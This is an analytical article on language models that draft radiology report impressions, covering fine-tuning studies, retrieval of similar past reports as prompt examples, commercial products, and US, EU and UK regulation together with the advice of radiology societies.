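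Computing costs are a weaker objection to training a model on radiology reports than they were. Sun, Leong and Li (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters in under 25 minutes on one modest graphics processor. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University used a smaller model, with 350 million parameters, that a hospital can train on an ordinary processor. They told a conference in late 2025 that it outperformed GPT-4o on tasks including impressions, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Clinical Applications of LLMs in Radiology* (2025). Staff time is probably the larger expense, since a hospital must prepare the reports and test the drafts again each time it retrains the model.

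### The San Francisco study

In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (2024), Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an open model from Google, on 282,525 CT, MRI and ultrasound reports from the University of California San Francisco Medical Center. The dataset was unusually large for the time. The model received the clinical history and everything else in the report except the impression, and learned to produce the impression that a senior radiologist had approved.

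The team then tested it on 35,124 other reports from the same hospital and 59,923 from a second one, a public hospital and trauma centre. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

| Type of scan | Home hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 46.51 | 40.74 |
| MRI | 44.20 | 37.89 |
| Ultrasound | 50.96 | 24.61 |

The abstract swaps the labels for MRI and ultrasound, but the results section and its table agree on the figures above.

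The ultrasound score fell by more than half, and Serapio and colleagues don't explain why. Emergency patients accounted for about 35% of the reports at the second hospital and 12% at the first, so the cases may have differed as well as the wording. This was also a fairly easy test of transfer, because the two hospitals belong to the same institution and both use structured reports that trainees draft and senior radiologists revise. Scores could fall further at a hospital in another city or country.

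Five chest radiologists then reviewed 60 chest CT reports from the home hospital without seeing the scans. They saw the model's impression for 40 reports and the original impression for the other 20. They rated each impression out of 4 and could edit it.

| Measure | Model | Original | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 3.56 | 3.75 | 0.009 |
| Grammar | 3.92 | 3.87 | 0.15 |
| Style | 3.37 | 3.54 | 0.08 |
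| Editing time (seconds) | 18.29 | 12.2 | 0.13 |
| Words changed | 12.32 | 5.74 | 0.003 |

The drafts were close to the originals but less accurate, and the difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Part of it could come from differences between the cases, because the readers didn't rate both versions of the same report. The difference in editing time could easily be due to chance. The 18 seconds don't show that the model saves time, because nobody measured how long a radiologist takes to write an impression from scratch.

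The average ratings hide differences between types of finding. For urgent findings, the model's impressions were rated 3.64 for accuracy, compared with 3.71 for the original impressions. The gap was wider for a mixed group that included scarring lung disease and nodules, at 3.40 compared with 3.86. The draft with the lowest accuracy rating named the wrong pattern of lung scarring, which the readers said could adversely affect the patient's care.

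The draft with the lowest style rating fits poorly with the claim that training teaches brevity. It included the size of a lymph node and the number of the image showing it, which radiologists usually leave out of an impression. But it omitted whether the findings were non-specific or raised concern for metastasis.

Some readers gave the lowest accuracy rating, 1 out of 4, to impressions that radiologists had written. The reports used for training presumably contain similar errors, and the training method would not remove them.

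### WiNGPT-7B and a much smaller set of reports

Ten days before the San Francisco paper appeared in September 2024, Lu Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a different approach in the journal *Radiology*. Their model, WiNGPT-7B, has 7 billion parameters. *Enhancing Radiology Reporting with Large Language Models* identifies Llama 2 as its starting point. Zhang's team continued the model's general training on 20 gigabytes of medical and other text, then fine-tuned it on 1.5 gigabytes of data that included only 800 radiology reports, each paired with instructions.

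In a test on reports from 3,988 patients, the model's drafts had a median recall of 0.775 and a median precision of 0.84 when compared with radiologists' final impressions. Recall falls when a draft misses content, and precision falls when it adds content that the radiologist's version lacks. The median F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.772. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that a quarter of the drafts scored below 0.578, so quality varied widely between cases.

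An expert panel also rated impressions for 1,014 of the patients. Of these cases, 911 were CT or MRI and the rest were X-rays or mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology-specific LLM generates professional report impressions*. The median score was 5 out of 5, but the panel was less satisfied with the specific diagnoses. The median could still be 5 if a substantial minority of drafts were poor, and it doesn't show how many were dangerous. The study also came from a single centre.

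Judging by WiNGPT-7B, a model may not need hundreds of thousands of reports if it has been trained on enough medical text. However, Tie and colleagues fine-tuned two models already trained on biomedical text, and neither clearly beat its general-purpose counterpart. They suggest that their large set of 31,370 training reports reduced the benefit of the earlier training, and that the biomedical text contained little about PET. Extra training on medical text may therefore help mainly when a hospital has few reports of its own.

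### Accuracy at other hospitals

Two other models also scored lower on reports from outside the hospitals where they were trained. LLM-RadSum's median F1 score, which measures shared wording much as ROUGE-L does, fell from 0.75 at its home hospital to 0.44 at four others. The ROUGE-L score of Tie and colleagues' model dropped by 29% on 100 outside PET/CT reports. These drops show that the local conventions a model learns at one hospital can be a disadvantage at another, though scores based on wording don't show how many more clinical errors the models made. LLM-RadSum's drop also complicates the comparison with GPT-4o, because the 1,800 reports included some from the hospital where LLM-RadSum was trained.

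One answer to the objection about new hospitals is to train on reports from many hospitals. Li, Wang and Miao (2026) fine-tuned their model, MIRA, on reports from a collection of 1.87 million at 42 hospitals in 22 Chinese provinces. They also adapted the prompt to the hospital and type of scan, which brought the drafts closer to the radiologists' impressions. MIRA beat GPT-4o on similarity and F1 score, and saved about 28 seconds of drafting per report, according to OC Academy. The result weakens the objection, at least within one country and language. MIRA also combines the two camps' approaches, since its ability to match local style comes partly from training and partly from the prompt.

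### Writing in one radiologist's style

Conventions differ between colleagues as well as between hospitals. Tie et al. trained their models on reports by 65 physicians and added a token identifying the report's author to the input. Changing only this token could turn a detailed impression into a concise one with a similar diagnosis.

Three physicians then reviewed drafts from the best model, PEGASUS, each written in the style of the physician who wrote the original report. When they reviewed their own cases, they found 32 of 36 drafts acceptable and rated their usefulness 4.08 out of 5 on average. Impressions dictated by other physicians scored about the same, at 4.03, while the reviewers' own original impressions scored 4.75.

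The reviewers gave the model's impressions and their colleagues' impressions similar scores, but for different reasons. Compared with the reviewers' own impressions, those by colleagues lost marks mainly for poor organisation and unnecessary additions, while the model's lost marks for factual errors, weak recommendations and poor interpretation. PEGASUS had learned the reviewers' style better than their judgement. A factual error may be harder to spot in an impression that reads as if the reviewer had written it.

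Sun and colleagues set out a more ambitious plan in August 2025, but tested only a small part of it:

| | Planned | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 957,134 from the University of Chicago | 500 for training |
| Personal style | Matching individual radiologists | Prompts for three kinds of reader |
| Human feedback | Further training on radiologists' feedback | No results |

The model may have been trained on even fewer than 500 reports. The settings allow at most 60 updates with two reports each, so it can have seen no more than 120 different reports.

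Fine-tuning raised the average ROUGE score from 0.385 to 0.420, but average factual consistency fell from 0.68 to 0.612, even though the paper's conclusion reports that it improved. Both averages come from only ten reports, so neither change is reliable. The consistency score is also flawed for this task because it measures whether the findings logically imply the draft. An impression that correctly interprets "filling defects" as "embolism" could therefore lose points.

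Two radiologists compared 200 of the drafts with the originals. They rated 145 as equal, 30 as worse and 14 as better. Sun and colleagues excluded the other 11, on which the radiologists disagreed. When the radiologists preferred a draft, it was often because it mentioned an incidental finding that the original had omitted. This favours the model, but it also shows that past impressions contain omissions that training can pass on.

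*Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (Li, Renner and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distinguish style from accuracy. The researchers trained a model to write reports from chest X-rays in radiologists' usual style. Its ROUGE-L score rose from 0.171 to 0.484, largely because the model had used the wrong format before this training. They describe the gain as evidence of better style rather than better clinical accuracy.

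### Whether better general models close the gap

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so the wins of LLM-RadSum and MIRA over it are weak evidence of how a trained model would compare with a current one. GPT-4.1, which Phadke and colleagues compared with a custom model, is only slightly newer. Newer general models also seem less prone to fabrication. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* reported low fabrication rates in GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they rewrote impressions for patients. But that task is easier than writing the impression, because a radiologist has already chosen what matters.

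Better general models can also help developers build better specialised ones. *WiNGPT-32B* (2026), which describes a later model in the WiNGPT family, used GPT-4 to produce training examples from 100 radiology reports and had experts correct them. The trained model beat GPT-4 at judging from reports whether a tumour had responded to treatment, although radiologists did better than both. A fairer test of fine-tuning would compare the trained model with a current general model that is given similar past reports from the hospital that supplied the training data.

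For now, hospitals have to choose without such a test. In an editorial published with the LLM-RadSum study and quoted by Carey, the radiologist Merel Huisman wrote that they could adapt a model locally, use the latest general model with privacy safeguards, work with a start-up, or wait for established suppliers to build custom tools into their products. Huisman regarded LLM-RadSum as a research output rather than a step towards a usable medical device.

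## Whether to use checked drafts now or wait for proof of safety

Many radiology practices already use drafted impressions. Rad AI, the company behind Phadke and colleagues' study, sells software that writes an impression when the radiologist clicks on that section of the report. Rad AI says on its product card that the software handles about 5 million reports a month from more than 200 health systems and radiology practices in the United States and Canada. It covers X-rays, CT, MRI, mammography and ultrasound. Rad AI also says the software learns each radiologist's style from their past reports and inserts follow-up advice from published guidelines.

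The market is still growing. Yale New Haven Health System will use Rad AI's reporting software across a network that performs more than 700,000 examinations a year, according to AuntMinnie's *Rad AI inks deal to deploy AI reporting across Yale's imaging network* (2026). DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the imaging company RadNet, launched a rival product in June 2026. Such software is less common in Britain. In a 2025 census, 11% of radiology departments there used AI to draft reports, which may include more than impressions, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*.

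### The case for using drafts now

The companies that sell these products, and some of their customers, think a draft is safe enough to use if a radiologist checks it. Rad AI expects radiologists to review and confirm every impression before signing the report. The radiologist has just looked at the scan and dictated the findings, so they are better placed to notice a mistake than anyone who reads the report later.

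The other argument for using checked drafts now is workload. DeepHealth's Madhu Jahagirdar, quoted in Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026), wants radiologists to "focus on review and refinement, rather than manual documentation". The company cites forecasts that the United States will be about 15% short of radiologists by 2029. Britain is already 2,300 short, by the Royal College's count. If drafts save time, waiting for proof of safety means patients wait longer for their results.

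How much time they save is less certain. Rad AI's *Save 60+ minutes per day* gives the company's own figure in its title. The Chinese model MIRA saved about 28 seconds per report, and at that rate a radiologist would have to finish almost 130 reports a day to save an hour. In the British census, only 24% of the departments that draft reports with AI said it reduced their workload, though that was the best result for any use of AI in radiology.

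Rad AI's website quotes Juan Jimenez, a radiologist at Carle Health, as saying that he doesn't have to edit anything in 90 to 95% of the impressions. The drafts may be very good, but a radiologist who had stopped reading them closely would also make few edits, so the figure can't show safety without a separate check of the signed reports.

### The case for waiting

*Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, states the opposite view most clearly. Before a hospital introduces any AI tool, the College wants scientific evidence that it is safe and accurate, and that it adds clinical value "across diverse real-world settings". It wants stronger evidence for tools that do more complex tasks or have more effect on patients. Merel Huisman's view of LLM-RadSum as a research output, despite its high ratings, is consistent with this position.

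The College writes about AI in general and doesn't discuss impressions separately or insist on prospective studies, which collect data as doctors use a tool on new patients. But there is a good argument for applying its principle to impressions by requiring such studies. Most published ratings come from readers who judged stored reports after the real decisions had been made. Patients depend on the report that a radiologist signs, which can be better or worse than the draft.

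Let $d$ be the share of drafts with a dangerous error, $m$ the share of those errors that the radiologist misses, and $h$ the share of impressions with a dangerous error when radiologists write them unaided. If we ignore any new errors that the radiologist adds while editing, drafts make the signed reports safer when

$$d \times m < h$$

Suppose that 2% of drafts ($d$) and 0.5% of unaided impressions ($h$) contain a dangerous error. Checked drafts are then safer only if radiologists miss less than a quarter of the draft errors ($m$). These numbers are invented, but they show why the two camps disagree about $m$. Ratings of stored reports can estimate $d$ and $h$, but not $m$ for a tired radiologist with forty more scans to read. The case for immediate use depends on $m$ being low.

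The studies are also too small to rule out rare dangerous errors. If reviewers find no dangerous errors in $n$ drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,800 drafts, the number of cases in the LLM-RadSum comparison, that upper limit is one in 600. At that rate, a product that handles 5 million reports a month would produce more than 8,000 dangerous drafts a month before review.

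However, a prospective study of ordinary size couldn't rule out rare errors either, which is a reason not to wait for one. To show that the rate of dangerous errors was below one in 10,000, researchers would have to check about 30,000 reports and find none. That many reports would be much easier to collect from hospitals that already use the software, provided someone checks a random sample of the signed reports against the scans.

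In June 2026 the Royal College called report drafting underused and saw "considerable scope" to expand AI for administrative tasks, while its president, Stephen Harden, said that evidence must lead the way. These positions are easy to reconcile if drafting an impression counts as administration, but less so if the draft contains a diagnosis.

### Four criteria in US law

The same difficulty arises in US law, which has to separate software that helps with paperwork from software that acts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The last column shows how they apply to software that drafts impressions from text alone.

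| Criterion | What the software must do | Impression software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal | Meets it if the input is only text |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information | Meets it, since the FDA lists radiology reports as an example |
| 3 | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Depends on whether it gives options or a single answer |
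| 4 | Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software | Depends on what the company discloses and how urgent the decision is |

Software must meet all four. A system that also takes in the X-ray fails the first, however carefully a radiologist checks its work.

Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The invented chest CT report contains both a list of options ("Recommend PET/CT or biopsy") and a specific diagnosis ("acute pulmonary embolism").

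The fourth criterion may be the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language the required input, the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient information. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based partly on the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and its use isn't urgent. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor can't tell which information it considered, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the advice.

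Dynamic prompting has a partial advantage here because the software can show the radiologist the past reports it retrieved. But the radiologist can't tell from a list of 15 reports why the model wrote "likely" instead of "possibly".

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022. It reissued the document on 29 January with a minor correction that removed leftover references to time-critical decisions. The guidance isn't legally binding.

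One of the new examples describes impression software almost exactly. The program analyses a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the report, including one specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional should review, revise and finalise the text.

For software like this example, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't plan to enforce the device requirements, but only where a single option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't changed its reading of the statute. Software that gives a single diagnosis still fails the third criterion, and the FDA could enforce the requirements again if it changed its policy.

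Two kinds of software fall outside the example, and the FDA continues to regulate them as devices:

- software that also analyses the image, to generate the findings or make measurements
- software that bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can verify and validate as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources"

The first exclusion matters for DeepHealth's product, which combines drafted impressions with AI-generated findings and measurements. The FDA assesses such products function by function, so any part that analyses images remains a device even if another part only drafts text.

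In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School, who regards the example as a reversal of the 2022 policy. Lotter says the FDA would have regulated this software under the earlier version because it gives a specific diagnostic recommendation, even though it works from text. He thinks the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases", but warns that a model could make a wrong recommendation that the clinician doesn't catch.

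Covington is more cautious and sees no fundamental shift towards deregulation. It notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" or explain how developers should decide when only one recommendation qualifies. This is awkward for impression software because the number of reasonable diagnoses varies from case to case. Definite filling defects in a lung artery may leave one, while a vague opacity may leave four. To stay within the policy, the same product would need to give one answer in the first case and a list in the second.

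Rad AI's product card lists regulatory approval as "Not applicable" and has a release date of September 2024, more than a year before the new guidance. The company doesn't give its legal reasoning there, but it may regard the product as a documentation tool. Covington notes that the FDA has previously treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four criteria. It is unclear how far that category extends.

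### Urgent findings

The FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive task or decision doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. The agency adds that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, increases when people have to act quickly. Enforcement discretion doesn't cover these uses either, because it requires software to meet the other criteria.

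Software that works from text can still be regulated as a medical device. Two of the FDA's examples of regulated devices use a radiologist's written report or reported findings on a suspected stroke. One determines whether to start a particular drug, and the other whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre.

An impression that reports a pulmonary embolism is slightly different, because the software drafts it for the radiologist and a different doctor decides on treatment. A company could therefore argue that its product is for writing reports, a task that isn't time-critical. But the referring doctor may act on the impression within minutes, and an emergency radiologist has little time to check it. According to Covington, the FDA hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A hospital that uses one product for both routine and emergency scans can't be sure that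 the January policy covers the emergency ones.

### Whether past reports are an accepted source

The exclusion for unverifiable sources raises a question about dynamic prompting, which uses past reports as examples. The FDA generally uses "well-understood and accepted sources" to mean those that reflect widely recognised knowledge and practice supported by scientific evidence. It mentions peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, consensus documents, and textbooks and reference information from accredited medical institutions, government agencies and professional organisations, but not past reports.

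A supporter of dynamic prompting could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because it concerns the information that software uses to generate a specific diagnostic recommendation. If the diagnosis follows from the new findings and a published guideline, and the old reports affect only the wording, they aren't the source of the recommendation. A qualified radiologist also signed each old report.

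The opposing argument seems stronger where the examples affect the content. A past report records one doctor's opinion about one patient, and nobody has validated it as evidence about the next. It may contain an omission or an outdated recommendation. ImpressionGPT's loop also showed that it is hard to limit the influence of old reports to style. When a draft and the retrieved impressions contain the same advice, it may be impossible to tell whether the advice came from a guideline or from the examples.

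Fine-tuning doesn't solve this problem, because a radiologist can't look up which past reports influenced a particular draft. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't address tools that rely on novel data sources or proprietary algorithms, so the legal status of retrieved reports is unsettled. The safest design under the current wording would take each diagnostic recommendation from a named guideline, show the radiologist which one, and use past reports only for format and phrasing.

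### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and accepted comments until 19 October. The FDA states on its web page for the paper that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) outlines a way to judge risk from how much the software does by itself and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It lists four levels of autonomy, from software that doesn't direct any action to software that is fully autonomous. An impression drafter that a radiologist checks would probably be near the low end for autonomy, but a missed cancer or embolism would be near the top for severity.

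For testing before sale, the FDA is considering a model based on how doctors qualify. A product would first go through benchmarking on standard test sets, and then through "clinical confirmation" with methods such as these:

- tests on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which the software runs on current cases but doesn't affect care
- judgement by clinicians
- prospective studies

Lenz explains that the second stage exists because benchmarks may miss problems with users, workflow or patient populations. This supports one premise of the case for waiting. But the FDA lists prospective studies as only one of several options, most of which would leave $m$ unknown. In shadow deployment, for example, radiologists don't sign reports based on the drafts, so they have no chance to miss an error in one.

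Another idea in the paper comes closer to supporting immediate use. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle whether impression software is a device. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington calls this a threshold issue for many developers and expects that formal policy could take months or years. In the meantime, companies have a reason to stay outside the device rules. After the paper came out, an FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI but none with generative AI. In the same article, the lawyer Suzanne Levy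 Friedman said that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

### European rules

European law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support that a professional can review. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that whether software counts as a medical device depends almost entirely on the purpose its maker claims for it. Software that only stores or transmits reports isn't a device, but software that turns findings into a diagnosis for a particular patient probably is, even if it never receives the image.

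The next step is to determine the software's risk class. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa, the second lowest of four. It moves up to class IIb if a decision based on it could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong impression could lead to any of these outcomes, so a company would have to justify a low class. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) gives official advice on applying the rule, but it isn't legally binding.

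An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above. An AI device that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing these duties, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm CMS gives the new date for high-risk AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, which is the relevant date for impression software that counts as a device.

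The delay doesn't affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. But the two laws may not overlap for long, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026).

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices in Britain. According to the Royal College, many products that transcribe consultations don't need the agency's approval, but some have come to need it after their makers added functions such as summarising with generative AI. A British hospital therefore can't assume that software that only summarises text is exempt from the device rules.

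### What the radiology societies advise

The American College of Radiology takes a position between the two views. At its 2026 annual meeting, its Council approved AI recommendations written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, as the College announced in *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026). The recommendations allow practices to use generative AI that the FDA doesn't regulate, including text-only tools, but with more local oversight than usual.

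The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the version put to the Council, calls for every practice to set its performance targets before testing a tool on its own data. Once a tool is in use, the practice should record how often radiologists accept, reject or override its output, and decide who has the authority to switch it off. For tools outside FDA regulation, the practice should also consider an ethics board review, extra monitoring and further legal checks. The practice and the radiologist remain liable for the patient's care.

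These steps would catch some of the problems found in the studies of fine-tuned models, such as the drop in scores at a second hospital. But the recommendations don't set a maximum error rate or require a prospective study. A practice could follow them and still not know how many dangerous errors its radiologists miss, unless it also checked signed reports.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists also supports AI with conditions. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), it recognises that AI could improve and speed up care, but stresses that users need to understand a tool's risks before using it on patients. The Royal College in London goes further on monitoring and wants a single national system for clinicians to report errors. It suggests limiting the system to AI medical devices, which would leave out any impression software that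 doesn't count as one.

The United States has a similar gap. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, in which practices can compare their AI tools' performance with national figures. The uses it listed in 2026 include detecting bleeding in the brain, pulmonary embolism and fractures of the neck, but not drafting impressions. In *Next-Gen AI, policy making and the future of radiology practice*, the College reports that it is working to extend the registry to models that draft radiology reports.

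## Whether retrieved examples improve accuracy or only wording

A similar old case may help a radiologist interpret a pattern of findings, or it may only show how colleagues usually phrase the impression. Hardly anyone disputes that retrieved examples bring a model's wording closer to the radiologist's, which saves editing time. The dispute is about whether the examples also reduce the model's clinical errors, which they would need to do to make patients safer.

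To separate gains in accuracy from changes in wording, a researcher would have to hold style constant and count clinical errors. Random reports from the same department already teach a model much of the house style, so the study should compare random examples with examples similar to the new case, all drawn from the same collection. Radiologists would then count the errors in drafts of about the same length and tone.

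Liu and colleagues came close to this in 2023 with GPT-4, but the factual scores below come from the program CheXbert, not a radiologist.

| Examples in the prompt | MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-L | MIMIC-CXR, factual | OpenI, ROUGE-L | OpenI, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 39.2 | 18.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 random | 30.9 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 45.0 |
| 100 similar | 38.4 | 47.4 | 59.8 | 47.3 |

On OpenI, replacing random examples with similar ones raised the wording score by almost 16 points and the factual score by about 2. Even that small factual gain may not reflect better accuracy. A draft that mentions a harmless old fracture loses points if the radiologist left it out, so a model can raise its factual score just by learning which findings the department usually leaves out.

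### What random examples already achieve

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, put zero, one or three random examples in the prompt. They tested nine models on Chinese reports from a cancer hospital in Beijing, 100 each of chest CT, PET-CT and ultrasound. Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist then scored the drafts of the five commercial models out of 5, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. These are the averages across models with no examples and with three:

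| Rating | CT | PET-CT | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.7 → 4.7 | 3.9 → 3.9 | 4.4 → 4.4 |
| Correctness | 4.0 → 4.1 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 3.7 → 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 2.1 → 3.7 | 2.8 → 3.1 | 2.1 → 3.7 |
| Likeness to a radiologist's writing | 2.6 → 3.7 | 2.7 → 2.9 | 2.6 → 3.7 |

The PET-CT column leaves out ERNIE Bot, because prompts with examples exceeded its input limit.

For CT and ultrasound, the examples mostly changed the style. Correctness also rose a little, but the examples did not especially resemble the patient's case, so the gain can't have come from using a similar case as a guide. Perhaps the shorter drafts contained fewer doubtful statements. For the long PET-CT reports, the examples had little effect, and Claude's conciseness score fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

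Adding examples also made some of the small open models fail more often. ChatGLM wrote an impression for all 100 ultrasound reports when it had no examples, but with three examples it wrote none for 15 of them. In most failures of this kind, it copied the new findings from the prompt and stopped. HuatuoGPT repeated itself in 3 ultrasound drafts without examples and in 28 with one. These models had only 6 or 7 billion parameters, and the commercial models of the time had neither problem, so a hospital that uses a current model is unlikely to see them.

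A single example doesn't reliably help even with wording. *Radiology Report Annotation Using Generative Large Language Models* (Altalla', Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 chest CT reports from the King Hussein Cancer Center in Jordan. When the prompt asked for a thorough interpretation, one example significantly raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score, but GPT-4 scored better without it. When the prompt asked for a short impression, the example didn't significantly change either model's score.

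The same study includes a retrieval pipeline that does not use dynamic prompting. It split the stored findings into 100-character pieces and searched them for answers to questions that a radiologist had written in advance. GPT-3.5 answered each question from the five best-matching pieces, and the pipeline then summarised the answers. The model never saw a past report paired with its impression, so the results don't show whether retrieved examples improve accuracy or only wording.

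The abstract describes this pipeline's BERTScore of 0.92 as superior. BERTScore compares words by meaning, so it gives credit for synonyms. But when Altalla' and colleagues compared the pipeline with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompted without examples, the differences in BERTScore weren't significant, and the pipeline's ROUGE-1 score was about 0.06 below GPT-3.5's. No clinician reviewed the outputs.

During testing, the pipeline also fabricated a reference to an X-ray and a fracture that appeared nowhere in the reports. Altalla' and colleagues traced the error to a timing fault in which part of the report arrived after the questions. A retrieval system can evidently cause errors by delivering too little text as well as the wrong text.

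### Searching by embedding instead of by label

ImpressionGPT chose its examples by comparing 14 condition labels. Most newer systems use embeddings. An embedding model converts the whole findings section into a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The system stores one list for each past report, calculates another for the new findings and ranks the old reports by how closely the lists agree. A common measure is cosine similarity. For lists $u$ and $v$ it is

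$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

Using embeddings removes several weaknesses of the labels. An embedding can reflect free air under the diaphragm or the side and size of an abnormality, and the method also works outside the chest.

The drawback of matching reports by their embeddings is that nobody decides what counts as similar. If a report has a dozen normal sentences and one alarming one, the normal sentences may dominate the embedding. Two reports that follow the same template can look alike even when the patients have different conditions, and the embeddings of "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" may be too close together. A radiologist can read the 14 labels and see why ImpressionGPT matched two reports, but can't see the reason for a match in an embedding of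 a thousand numbers.

### The lung-clot study

The fullest comparison of similar and random examples is *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* (Sorin, Collins and colleagues, July 2026). The team collected 11,998 reports of CT pulmonary angiography, the scan used to look for clots in the lungs, from 10,681 Mayo Clinic patients. They put 11,399 of the reports in the retrieval store and tested on the other 599.

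GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B wrote each impression from the findings without examples, with the same random examples for every case, and with the examples whose findings had embeddings most similar to those of the current case. Prompts with examples held 3, 5 or 10 of them. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The ranges below cover all these settings.

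| Score | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, retrieved | Llama, no examples | Llama, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.348–0.366 | 0.441–0.468 | 0.252–0.374 | 0.365–0.497 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162–0.177 | 0.259–0.289 | 0.094–0.171 | 0.202–0.323 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.256–0.273 | 0.353–0.381 | 0.172–0.276 | 0.294–0.425 |
| BERTScore | 0.273–0.300 | 0.351–0.382 | 0.121–0.302 | 0.262–0.435 |

Random examples helped, and retrieved examples helped more in every configuration. Scores were highest with ten examples and a temperature of 0.

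So the resemblance between cases does add something. But it may still be style, because radiologists use different stock phrases for different kinds of case, and a similar example shows the right one. Sorin and colleagues seem to favour this reading. They write that retrieval turns random examples into "this is how we talk about this kind of case".

Their sample outputs are consistent with that interpretation. In one case, the radiologist wrote that the scan was negative for acute pulmonary embolism and showed no acute findings. With retrieved examples, GPT-4o reproduced this text word for word and scored a perfect 1.0. Without examples, it wrote five items that also ruled out an embolism and described the granulomas, aorta and lymph nodes. This longer draft is tedious, but it doesn't contradict the radiologist.

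Another case is harder to judge. The radiologist called the chest negative, but GPT-4o listed several incidental findings both with and without examples. Its draft without examples mentioned a 12 × 7 mm thyroid nodule but gave no advice. When given examples, it recommended an ultrasound and described a liver lesion as "consistent with" rather than "likely" a cyst or haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels). The retrieved reports may have prompted both changes. The draft's ROUGE-L score of 0.059 doesn't show whether the patient needs the ultrasound.

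A radiologist reviewed only the 50 drafts from each model with the lowest ROUGE-L scores. Among GPT-4o's drafts, 37 had the wrong priorities or redundant detail, 5 contained a fabrication and 3 an omission. Among Llama's, 34 were cut short or malformed, 9 contained a fabrication and 4 an omission. These counts don't compare the prompting methods, so they can't show whether retrieval made fabrications more or less common. The selection would also miss a draft that matched the radiologist-written impression except for one dangerously wrong word.

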